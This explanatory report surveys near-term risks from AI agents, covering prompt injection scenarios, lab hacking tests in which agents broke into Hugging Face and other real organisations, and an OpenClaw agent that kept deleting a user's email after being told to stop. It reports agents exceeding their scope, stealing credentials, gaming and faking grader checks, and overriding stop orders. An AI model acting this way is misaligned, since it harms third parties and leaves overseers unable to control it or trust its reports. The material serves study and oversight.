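# Near-term risks of AI agents halting institutions, taking over personal computers and controlling money

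## What AI agents can reach, and the three failures in question

An AI agent is a language model, like the one behind a chatbot, connected to tools that let it carry out a task over many steps without a person approving each one. The tools may be a web browser, a mailbox, a command line on somebody's computer or a bank's payment service. Hobbyists built the first such agents in 2023, and most got stuck. In *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024) asked one to reserve a library book, and it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. Two years later, agents are ordinary commercial products. OpenAI's launch page for *GPT-6 Astra*, released in September 2026, advertises the model for filling in online forms, updating customer records, organising a calendar, drafting emails and installing software.

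An agent that can do those things can also do them wrongly or for the wrong person. The three harms considered here are an institution being halted, a personal computer being taken over, and money being transferred when it should not be.

### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. A layer of ordinary software around it, which engineers call scaffolding, turns the text into actions. One errand runs like this:

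1. A person types an instruction, such as "pay the glove supplier's invoice that came this morning".
2. The scaffolding passes the instruction to the model, along with a list of the available tools.
3. The model returns a tool call, a short piece of text that names a tool and its inputs: search the mailbox for the supplier's name, say.
4. The scaffolding runs that search on the real mailbox and adds the result to the model's input.
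5. From this longer input the model produces the next tool call, and the loop repeats until the model produces a closing message, the scaffolding reaches a limit of time or cost, or somebody stops it.

Unlike a standing order at a bank, an agent works out its steps as it goes. It receives its user's instructions and a stranger's email as text in the same input, which makes prompt injection possible. In a prompt injection, someone plants text in a page, file or message, and an agent that reads the text follows it as if its user had written it.

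Toner and colleagues treat the difference between agents and other software as a matter of degree. A system is more agentic the more complex its goals and surroundings are, the more it plans for itself and the more directly it acts. By these measures, a personal assistant is moderate on goals and planning but fairly high on direct action. Direct action matters most for the harms here, because even a mediocre agent can empty a bank account if it has the login.

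### Permissions, and one invoice

A credential is a password, key or token that proves to a system who is making a request. A permission allows that account or program to read, change, send or spend something. An agent usually starts with neither, so someone has to give it both.

The easiest way to give an agent access to a bank account is to let it work in a browser where the owner has already logged in. It can then do nearly everything the owner can, and the bank's computers receive the same requests the owner's clicks would send. A narrower way is to issue a token that allows only certain actions. A read-only token, for example, lets a program view data but not change it or move money. The owner can also open a separate account for the agent, with its own limits.

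Instructions constrain an agent much less reliably than permissions do. "Never pay more than £500 without asking me" is text in the model's input, and the model will probably follow it, but it could still attempt a larger payment. A £500 limit at the bank would block that payment regardless of the model's output.

Take a small dental clinic whose manager asks an agent to pay a £480 invoice for gloves. The exact systems vary from office to office, but a typical run touches all of these:

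| System | What the errand needs | What the same connection often opens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mailbox | Find the invoice, send the supplier a confirmation | Years of correspondence, and the power to write in the manager's name |
| Computer and its files | Save the invoice, run the scaffolding | Other documents, installing software, deleting files |
| Model provider's servers | Process the invoice and return the next step | Whatever else the agent picks up on the way |
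| Supplier's website | Check the amount and the account number | Any text that the site's owner, or an intruder, has put on the page |
| Accounting software | Match the invoice to an order, mark it as paid | Stored bank details of every supplier |
| Saved passwords | Log in to the bank | Logins for every other site in the store |
| Bank | Send £480 to one supplier | Payments to anyone, up to the account's limit |

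The rows together pose a greater risk than any one of them alone. Many services send password-reset links by email, so an agent with a mailbox and a browser may be able to enter accounts that nobody meant it to use. A careful clinic would make the agent stop for approval before the payment, but that check would not cover the other six rows.

### Three outcomes and three routes

An institution has halted when it cannot deliver its service, for example when a clinic turns patients away or a bank's customers cannot withdraw cash. Even a serious leak of patient records does not count as a halt unless treatment stops.

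A computer has been taken over when an intruder can run commands on it without the owner's permission. The intruder may be a human criminal or an AI agent whose operator never meant it to be there.

Money has moved without its owner's informed consent when the owner did not knowingly agree to the payment or to a rule that covers it. The manager's agreement to send £480 to the glove supplier did not cover paying the same bill twice, or paying into a new account whose number a fraudster had slipped in. A loss on a bad investment does not count as this failure if the agent had clear authority to invest.

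Each of these failures can happen in three ways, which differ in whose agent was involved and whose purpose it served.

An agent exceeds its instructions when, while working on its operator's task, it takes an action that the instructions forbade or did not cover. OpenAI built a test for this after its agents broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so 48% of the time without the safeguards of the released product, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. These are OpenAI's own figures, from GPT-6 Astra's launch page, and a 0% result on one test does not show how the model would behave in other situations.

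A hijacked agent follows an outsider's instructions while using its owner's permissions. When an attacker uses an agent on purpose, by contrast, the agent belongs to the attacker or takes its orders from him from the start, and nothing about it has malfunctioned. The clinic again supplies the examples, all of them invented:

| | The institution cannot deliver its service | Someone else controls a computer | Money moves without informed consent |
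| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent exceeds its instructions | Told to free up disk space, the agent deletes the appointment book, and the clinic closes for two days | Told to finish a slow job, the agent finds a supplier's login in a shared folder and runs the job on the supplier's server | Told to pay one invoice, the agent also signs up for a year's supply at a discount |
| An outsider hijacks the agent | Text hidden in an email leads the agent to cancel every appointment that week | Text on a web page leads the agent to install a remote-control program on the reception computer | Text in an invoice leads the agent to send the payment to a stranger's account |
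| An attacker uses an agent on purpose | A gang's agent breaks into the clinic's network and locks the patient records for ransom | A criminal's agent searches for unprotected computers and takes over the clinic's | A thief with a stolen bank password has his agent send out the clinic's savings |

Some cases do not fit neatly into the grid. If an agent pays a forged invoice that contains no planted instructions, that is ordinary invoice fraud with the agent in the clerk's role. The routes can also look identical to the victim, because a bank statement shows the same transfer whether the agent misread its task or followed a stranger's instructions. Victims need the agent's logs to tell the routes apart, and they do not always have them.

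A harder problem for the grid is a failure in which every agent does its job. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, an article on security writer Bruce Schneier's website, presents a fictional example set in July 2028. A minor bug takes down a large internet provider. Its customers' agents rush to rent servers from other firms, and those firms' agents treat the rush as a cyberattack and lock new customers out. Companies fall back on their own machines, which draw so much power that the utilities' agents start rolling blackouts. Institutions have already failed together without an attacker. In 2024, a faulty update from a cybersecurity firm grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world, though no AI agent was involved.

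### What counts as near-term, and how much agents can do unaided

"Near-term" covers systems in use in late November 2026 and those likely to arrive within about a year. The newest include GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which became available on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI markets GPT-6.2 Astra for tasks such as building a valuation workbook or drafting an investment memo.

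The best-known yardstick for such systems comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* ranks tasks by how long a human expert needs for them, and fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. In simplified form the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the model's "50% time horizon", the length at which its chance is one half. The horizon measures difficulty. It is not the time for which an agent can run alone, a misreading that METR corrects on the same page; on tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people.

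By the spring of 2026 the horizon had reached about 16 hours, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR warns that its task set gives unreliable readings beyond that point. Readings below it were already imprecise. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's 12-hour estimate for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, came with a range of 5 to 66 hours.

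Success half the time is also a low bar. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% threshold does not address reliability at all. Mythos Preview's horizon was about 16 hours at 50% success but about 4 hours at 80%. Those two figures give a b of 1 in the formula, which would place 99% success at tasks of roughly ten minutes. Even at 99%, a clinic that pays a hundred invoices a month would notice one wrong payment in every hundred. The ten-minute figure is only a rough illustration, because the formula is weakest for tasks of about that length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI systems hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. METR publishes no 99% figure because it would need many more tasks to measure one.

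The tasks are less messy than office work and come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences from real work that METR concedes: a computer can score every task, no other agents take part, and mistakes carry a penalty in very few tasks. Paying a bill, by contrast, involves other parties, some of them dishonest, and a wrong transfer can be hard to recover.

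On 20 November, METR published a new edition with much longer and more open-ended tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but the models remain weaker where a task calls for judgment. METR asked the models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful.

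OpenAI has a second measure, taken from its own researchers' daily work. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed without help 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), that part of the rise may come from researchers choosing different tasks to hand over. The completion rate also varied widely by type of task. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

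Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such company data are evidence against the steep forecasts. He estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favour, and about 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from the benchmarks give task lengths more than thirty times longer. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes a small test in which the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's tasks and found that none met the standard it expects of an employee.

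How reassuring this is depends on the route. Poor reliability makes an owner's agent more likely to do something nobody asked for. It is only a limited obstacle to an attacker, who can often try again after a failure and may need to succeed only once. Several of the harms in the grid also take only a few minutes of work, which is well within even Naam's figures.

### Who is worried, and who doubts it

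The most prominent warnings concern harms larger than the closure of a clinic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or a government would be overthrown. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports his remark and calls that timescale an outlier even among people who fear such outcomes, most of whom expect them to be years away.

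The doubters include people who know the systems well. In *Worries about AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenario* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Business Standard, Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun thinks a takeover of the internet is unlikely any time soon. Vishal Misra of Columbia University says the agents in OpenAI's summer incidents did what their training rewarded, inside sandboxes (computing environments meant to isolate a program from outside systems) that had very lax security. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, calls the Hugging Face break-in negligence.

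Misra and Guerrero-Saade don't dispute that the agents got out, but they object to the word "rogue" and blame the people who built and ran the tests. If they are right, the danger depends heavily on how people set agents up, and a careless set-up can do harm with the models already on sale.

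## Why agents under test broke into outside systems

The best evidence on agents that exceed their instructions comes from the companies that build them. Before releasing a model, these companies test how well it can hack, usually with some safeguards switched off to measure its full ability. Between April and July 2026, agents in several of these tests reached the computers of organisations that had no part in the tests. No outsider had hijacked the agents, and nobody had told them to attack these organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic both confirm that their agents reached outside computers.

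### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, were supposed to be doing exercises that OpenAI had given them. The exercises came from ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures hacking skill. In each one, the agent has to exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Under the instructions, any other method counts as a failure.

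From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these exercises, each in its own sandbox without direct internet access. About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. OpenAI ran the agents without the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests in its products.

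Some of the exercises have no solution, because the named flaw gives no way to reach the flag. The benchmark's designers did not intend this. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that 198 of the 898 exercises have never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on these kept looking for another way to pass. On 8 July, one of them found that it could leave short messages in an internal service that the sandboxes shared, and it posted a request for help. Other agents found the message and answered.

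Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, pieced together what happened next from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the messages. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. More than 50 agents were posting within a few hours of the first message. By 13 July about 1,200 had joined and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

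The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One of them sent out roughly a tenth of all work assignments while it was active, and the agents that accepted these often delegated parts of the work. Agents near the end of their computing budgets handed over their notes. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run an experiment that might help the rest, occasionally after other agents had pressed them to.

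By this time agents had got out of the test environment and onto the public internet. On 10 July one found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and shared them on the message board. The next afternoon an agent ran its own commands on Hugging Face's production systems, which run the live service. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand joined the attack, and about 700 agents took part in total. In under 13 hours they went from a single process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

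The agents' access was much wider than the known damage. According to OpenAI, agents ran commands in 41 worker processes on Hugging Face's dataset servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They collected credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging. They also submitted a change to its private source code, but the change never went into the product. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications, and the company checked its published software and found it clean. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seem to concern hacking benchmarks.

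Customer accounts at two other companies played a smaller part. Agents broke into a customer's workspace at the cloud provider Modal and used it as a staging post. They also stored files in a stranger's account at another company, which OpenAI does not name.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, when its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged it. On 13 July the company locked out the remaining agents. It then used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. It tried commercial models first, but their providers blocked the work because the providers' filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model, and ran it on its own machines.

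Luck may have helped. At about 01:30 on 12 July a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process killed them but don't know which one.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alert drew OpenAI's staff to strange activity in its research systems, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored. Agents had also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, some by reusing key material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

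### What the agents were looking for

OpenAI describes the attack mainly as an attempt to find the answers, but according to the transcripts, agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any exercise within hours of the first message. They held these flags back because a published paper on ExploitGym had led them to expect a second check, in which another model would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the named flaw. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so an agent that submitted its flag would have passed.

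Hundreds of agents tried to fool an examiner that did not exist, and they searched Hugging Face mainly for clues to how it worked. Wijk and colleagues had a model sort the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest hour. Ninety-seven mentioned the scoring system, which was the main motive for about 60, and 89 mentioned solutions or records of earlier attempts, which were the main motive for about 30. The investigators had no time to check the sorting in detail, so these figures are rough.

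In their chains of thought, the reasoning such models write out before acting, the agents often acknowledged the limits they were crossing. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then justified continuing on the grounds that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it.

Objections occasionally changed what an agent did. One agent declined to take part because it classed the activity as malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering, which means manipulating a person to gain access. No agent tried to alert a human, and the investigators' search found at most six that considered it.

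Many agents plainly recorded that they had no authority to be in Hugging Face's systems, which contradicts a July report in Fortune (2026) that the AI did not know it was hacking. The same report quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The transcripts fit his remark fairly well. One agent held a key that could have deleted Hugging Face's servers, but it left them running because of the ethical risk. It still went on using stolen credentials.

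The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent faked the recorded output of a command, though all the fakes the investigators found were small trials. The agents aimed these efforts at the examiner they imagined. They also often reasoned about getting past automatic security checks, and a few put innocent-looking labels on malicious files, but signs that they wanted to deceive people were rare and weak.

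That last finding deserves some caution. The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies, but they are not confident that they would have noticed one.

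### What Anthropic found in its own records

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its past tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) covers 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of these runs, the model broke into the live systems of real organisations, three in total.

The models again had to find a flag, this time on a fictional company's network. Anthropic told them in the prompt that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. The test environment belonged to an outside firm, Irregular, and a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the internet connection open. The models had been through their usual safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that protect Anthropic's products.

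| Model | How a real organisation became involved | What the agent reached | What happened when signs appeared that the target was real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The fictional company shared a name with a real website | Credentials, and a database with several hundred rows of live data | It continued in all four runs, and in two it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise |
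| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | The agent published a malicious software package in a public registry | The package ran on 15 real systems, and the agent used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company | It concluded that it was still in a simulation and continued |
| An internal research model (one run) | The agent could not reach its fictional target and scanned about 9,000 others | One company's internet-facing application | It stopped |

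The Mythos 5 run was a supply-chain attack, in which harm spreads through software that others trust and install. The agent's package stayed public for about an hour before the registry's security system removed it. To publish it, the agent needed an email account, and at one point it tried and failed to get money for a phone number to open one. Early on, the agent reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet connection were real. It then dismissed this concern, partly because the system's calendar showed 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged.

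The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything, so a victim with ordinary monitoring may never learn that an agent was inside. Six runs in 141,006 is a low rate, about one in 23,500, but it counts only runs that ended in a real break-in. A fourth incident came to light later. After a further scan, Anthropic reported no other cases of similar or worse severity, and traced all four incidents to tests built by the same partner.

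In a separate incident, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. This breached confidentiality but did not halt Medicare's operations.

### Training, scope and isolation

Reinforcement learning may be one reason for this behaviour. In this training, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the result, and the behaviour that led to a high score becomes more likely. A grader that checks only the result rewards cheating as much as an honest solution. Researchers call such cheating reward hacking.

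In a simplified model of the incentive, let p be the chance that honest work earns the reward, and c the chance that a shortcut earns it without the grader noticing. If the rewards are equal and failure carries no extra penalty, training favours the shortcut whenever c is greater than p. On an impossible task p is zero, so training favours any shortcut that sometimes works.

OpenAI found shortcuts of this kind in the training of the models involved at Hugging Face. In one task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on a mock social media site, but the site had no function for setting the time. The agent explored its environment, found that its browser had administrator rights, took control of the machine and changed the time, and it received a reward. Such probing became more common over part of one training run behind the research model. The overall rate of improvised communication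 between agents stayed roughly the same, but serious cases, such as an agent sharing data it should not have, rose sharply.

The impossible exercises then gave the model many chances to use what it had learned. The 198 unsolved exercises make up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved exercise was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other. Participation on the message board also rose with the amount of reasoning that OpenAI allowed an agent, which for some agents was far more than OpenAI's products offer.

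Ambiguous scope explains more about Anthropic's incidents than about the ExploitGym case. Anthropic's prompt set no limits on where to look for the flag, and it was wrong about the internet connection. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. ExploitGym's instructions were clearer, and the agents discussed them at length while looking for ways around them.

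The message board may still have made the scope of the test less clear to the agents. Wijk and colleagues suggest that agents may have treated requests from other agents as instructions, and one OpenAI researcher pointed out to them that training had rewarded cooperation in some settings. If that is right, the mechanism resembles prompt injection, except that the instructions came from other agents instead of an outsider.

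Weak isolation gave the agents their opening. All the sandboxes depended on one internal service for software packages, and for a time they shared a single credential for it. OpenAI had about two months of warnings before the attack:

- On 8 May an agent in training, stuck on a task that needed files it could not reach, tried to break out through the service and failed.
- On 12 and 13 May agents began leaving notes for one another there.
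- By 26 May agents had used the service to reach the internet, and around that time an internal team observed both the notes and the forbidden access.
- On 26 June agents obtained administrator rights over the service.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, and those on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the service and took it down. OpenAI found the intrusion, replaced the service and restricted what agents could do with it.
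- On 7 July the hacking tests resumed.

A day later the agents found a new way to leave messages. The research model was already familiar with the idea because part of its training had taken place while the earlier message board was in use. OpenAI's report says the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents had not grasped how much the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

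### Misaligned models or negligent companies

Misra and Guerrero-Saade blame the people who built and ran the tests rather than rogue agents, and the record of May to July strongly supports them. OpenAI concedes in its report that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

The competing description is that the models were misaligned, meaning that they did not behave as their developers intended. OpenAI itself calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". One of the independent investigators goes further in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, calling the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last.

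Despite the quarrel over the word "rogue", these views are largely compatible, because a negligent company can train a misaligned model. Misra's explanation, that training rewarded the behaviour, is close to the usual account of how misalignment arises.

The two views still lead to different predictions. If poor testing practice was the main cause, the break-ins should mostly stop once companies fix their sandboxes. If the main cause was the models' tendency to override limits when they get stuck, they will still have that tendency elsewhere, including on customers' computers.

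People can be negligent without meaning any harm. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, believes there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Schneier compares the case with the Morris worm, an experiment that escaped and spread across the early internet in 1988, and asks why OpenAI does not face charges.

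An agent's reasoning is more useful because it can show whether the agent knew that its target was real or off limits. If a prompt wrongly describes a real company as part of a simulation, an attack on that company may be an honest mistake, and a better prompt could prevent it. If the agent writes that a target is off limits and then attacks it, clearer instructions may not help much. Many of the Hugging Face transcripts show the second pattern. Anthropic's cases are mixed because the prompt was false, but in all four Opus 4.7 runs the model continued after recognising that the system was real.

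A controlled experiment would be better still. Researchers could run several models in the same leaky environment, then run one model in several versions of it, repairing the leaks one at a time. OpenAI has done parts of this, and the results suggest that both the environment and the model matter. In preliminary experiments, giving models the standing instructions and supporting software of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, reduced their tendency to attack outside infrastructure during ExploitGym to less than 1% of its previous level. But if the conditions were the same, the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's 48% and GPT-6 Astra's 0% on OpenAI's later test of out-of-scope behaviour must come largely from the models.

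Training records could show whether a company had taught its agents the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants inquiries of this kind to examine whether particular training runs reinforced it, and whether the planned fixes address the cause. OpenAI says its training did reinforce the behaviour. Wijk and colleagues could not verify this because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question. The agreement also excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

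Anthropic's position has shifted as it has investigated further. In July it described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it still blamed operational security but added two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. The argument from the calendar in the Mythos 5 run is a good example of motivated reasoning. METR has agreed to investigate these incidents independently.

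The evidence supports both charges in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI resumed its tests after agents had broken out of the same kind of environment, and it had trained a model that often treated the limits of its task as obstacles. It is much less certain how far that tendency extends beyond hacking tests.

### How often agents go out of scope

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, counted 19 unsanctioned actions in its cybersecurity testing, spread over 10 of 122 runs. One of the models it tested, Claude Mythos 5, took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet, the Institute reported on 4 August. According to Anthropic, the Institute deliberately gave the model internet access and ran it without the model's cyber safeguards. A faulty sandbox therefore cannot explain that case, though the missing safeguards may help explain it.

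Ten runs in 122 is a rate of 8.2%. For a batch of several runs, the chance that at least one goes out of scope is

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − r)^n

where r is the rate for a single run and n is the number of runs. With r = 10/122 and n = 20, the result is about 82%. A rate that sounds modest for one run makes an incident likely over a few weeks of testing.

The 82% is a rough estimate. With a sample of 122 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the rate per run is about 4.5% to 14.4%, which puts the chance of at least one incident in 20 runs between 60% and 96%. The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, which the agents at Hugging Face were not. In the extreme case where all 20 runs behave alike, the chance of any incident drops to 8%, but an incident would involve all 20 agents.

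*GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that, in the Institute's simulations, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its scope, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off for Astra.

The Institute's test and OpenAI's own test measure different things, which could explain why their results seem to conflict. In OpenAI's test, Astra stayed within its target every time and Sol did not. The Institute's figure counts completed attacks, which take skill as well as a disposition to try, so a stronger model could score higher simply because more of its attempts succeed. Alternatively, Astra's restraint in OpenAI's test may depend on details of that test.

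These rates don't apply directly to an agent that pays invoices or sorts email. The testers asked the models to hack, so the agents were already searching for weaknesses when they went out of scope. A dental clinic's agent isn't asked to hack, and it normally runs with the safeguards that the testers removed. If those safeguards cut the 8.2% rate a hundredfold, roughly the reduction OpenAI found on a different test, the chance that at least one of 20 runs goes out of scope would fall from 82% to under 2%.

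That lower figure isn't a forecast for the clinic either, because the clinic's agent might run a thousand times a year. At the reduced rate, the chance of at least one out-of-scope run over the year would then rise back to about 56%. Most of those runs might do something trivial, like opening the wrong folder. But the agent uses real logins and handles real money, and the clinic, unlike the laboratories, probably has nobody reading the transcripts.

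## Assistants that run on a personal computer, and their mistakes

OpenClaw is the best-known AI agent that people install on their own computers. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version in November 2025. The program is free and open source, so anyone can run or change it. Its owner sends a request through a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Telegram, and the agent carries it out on a home computer. Unlike the agents in the laboratories' hacking tests, it works with its owner's real email, files and accounts, and usually nobody is watching.

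### How OpenClaw works on a home machine

A program called the gateway runs all the time and connects the messaging apps, the computer and the language model. A typical request goes like this:

1. The owner sends a message from a phone.
2. The gateway checks who sent it. By default, most messaging channels answer a stranger with a pairing code, which the owner has to approve before the agent will take that person's messages.
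3. The gateway collects the conversation so far, along with files of standing instructions and notes, and sends them to a model. The model usually runs on the servers of a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI.
4. OpenClaw acts as the scaffolding and runs the model's tool calls on the home computer until the job is done.
5. OpenClaw saves a record to disk and replies to the owner.

The commands in the fourth step run with the rights of the owner's account, so the agent can normally open, change or delete any file that the owner can. According to OpenClaw's May 2026 security guide, these commands run without approval prompts by default, which it describes as a deliberate choice for a machine with one trusted user. A sandbox is available, but the owner has to switch it on, and this was still true of version 2.0, released on 30 August.

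Perhaps few people isolate such an agent before using it. James Wilson, technology editor of the security programme Risky Business, told Krebs on Security (2026) that he would not use one without isolating it, but he thinks that "a lot of people are just spinning this up on their laptop".

An OpenClaw agent's memory is a set of files. *OpenClaw Architecture*, by theagentstack, explains that using OpenClaw doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The agent writes notes to disk and reads them back later. It can therefore remember a preference for weeks, but a wrong note or a forgotten instruction can also affect its work long afterwards.

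OpenClaw keeps login files for WhatsApp and the model provider, and transcripts of past sessions, in a folder on the computer's disk. Any program that can read the folder can read these files. This makes the folder a good target for thieves, particularly if the owner installs a malicious skill or leaves the gateway open to the internet.

OpenClaw can also act without a prompt. TechRadar's *Here are the OpenClaw security risks you should know about* describes its "heartbeat", which wakes the agent on a schedule and lets it act. The agent can also create scheduled jobs that keep running after the conversation that led to them ends. According to OpenClaw's *Security* page, an agent with the messaging tool can by default send messages in conversations and on messaging services other than those its instructions came from.

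### Home computer, browser or provider's server

Not every assistant has this much access. Project Mariner, a research prototype from Google DeepMind, was a Chrome extension that read web pages, clicked and filled in forms. Other assistants run entirely on the provider's servers. In their simplest forms, the three arrangements compare as follows:

| Where the assistant works | What it can read | What it can delete | What it can send |
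| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On the owner's computer, with the owner's rights | Local files, saved credentials and every connected account | Local files and programs, and anything those accounts allow | Email, chat messages and files, from the owner's accounts |
| Inside the owner's browser | Open pages, and sites where the owner is logged in | Whatever those sites let the owner delete | Web forms, and messages through webmail or social media |
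| On the provider's servers | Files the owner uploads and accounts the owner connects | Its own working copies, and anything the connected accounts allow | Whatever the connected accounts allow |

An assistant confined to a browser or a server can't normally wipe the owner's hard disk. But if the owner connects a mailbox to it, it can empty that mailbox, just as an assistant running on the owner's computer can.

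Where an agent runs also affects when it works and how its owner can stop it. In February 2026, Anthropic added scheduled tasks to Cowork, an assistant in a desktop app. The tasks ran only while the computer was awake and the app was open, which programmer Simon Willison called an important limitation on his blog, where he hoped for a cloud version (Willison, 2026). The limitation is also useful for safety because closing the laptop stops the agent, which it would not do if the agent ran on a server or a second computer.

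### The deletion of Summer Yue's email

Summer Yue is director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, where her job is to make AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she asked OpenClaw, an AI agent she was running on a Mac mini, to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete. She told it "don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting emails anyway.

Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's account and a screenshot of the conversation. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then to stop and do nothing, and finally "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands. It labelled one of them a "nuclear option" that would put everything older than 15 February in the trash unless it was already on a list of mail to keep. Another label was an instruction to keep looping until all the old mail was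 gone. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and shut down its processes there.

By then the agent had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. She may have been able to restore most of them, because the label in the screenshot refers to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps messages for 30 days. Neither Windows Central nor Krebs on Security reports whether she did.

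The agent's part in this is confirmed by its owner, who described the incident and published the commands. Her account mentions no outsider, so this is a case of an agent exceeding its instructions. The institution she works for did not halt, and nobody took over her computer. The case matters because the user was an expert and the agent still did the one thing she had clearly told it not to do.

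### How an instruction drops out of a long conversation

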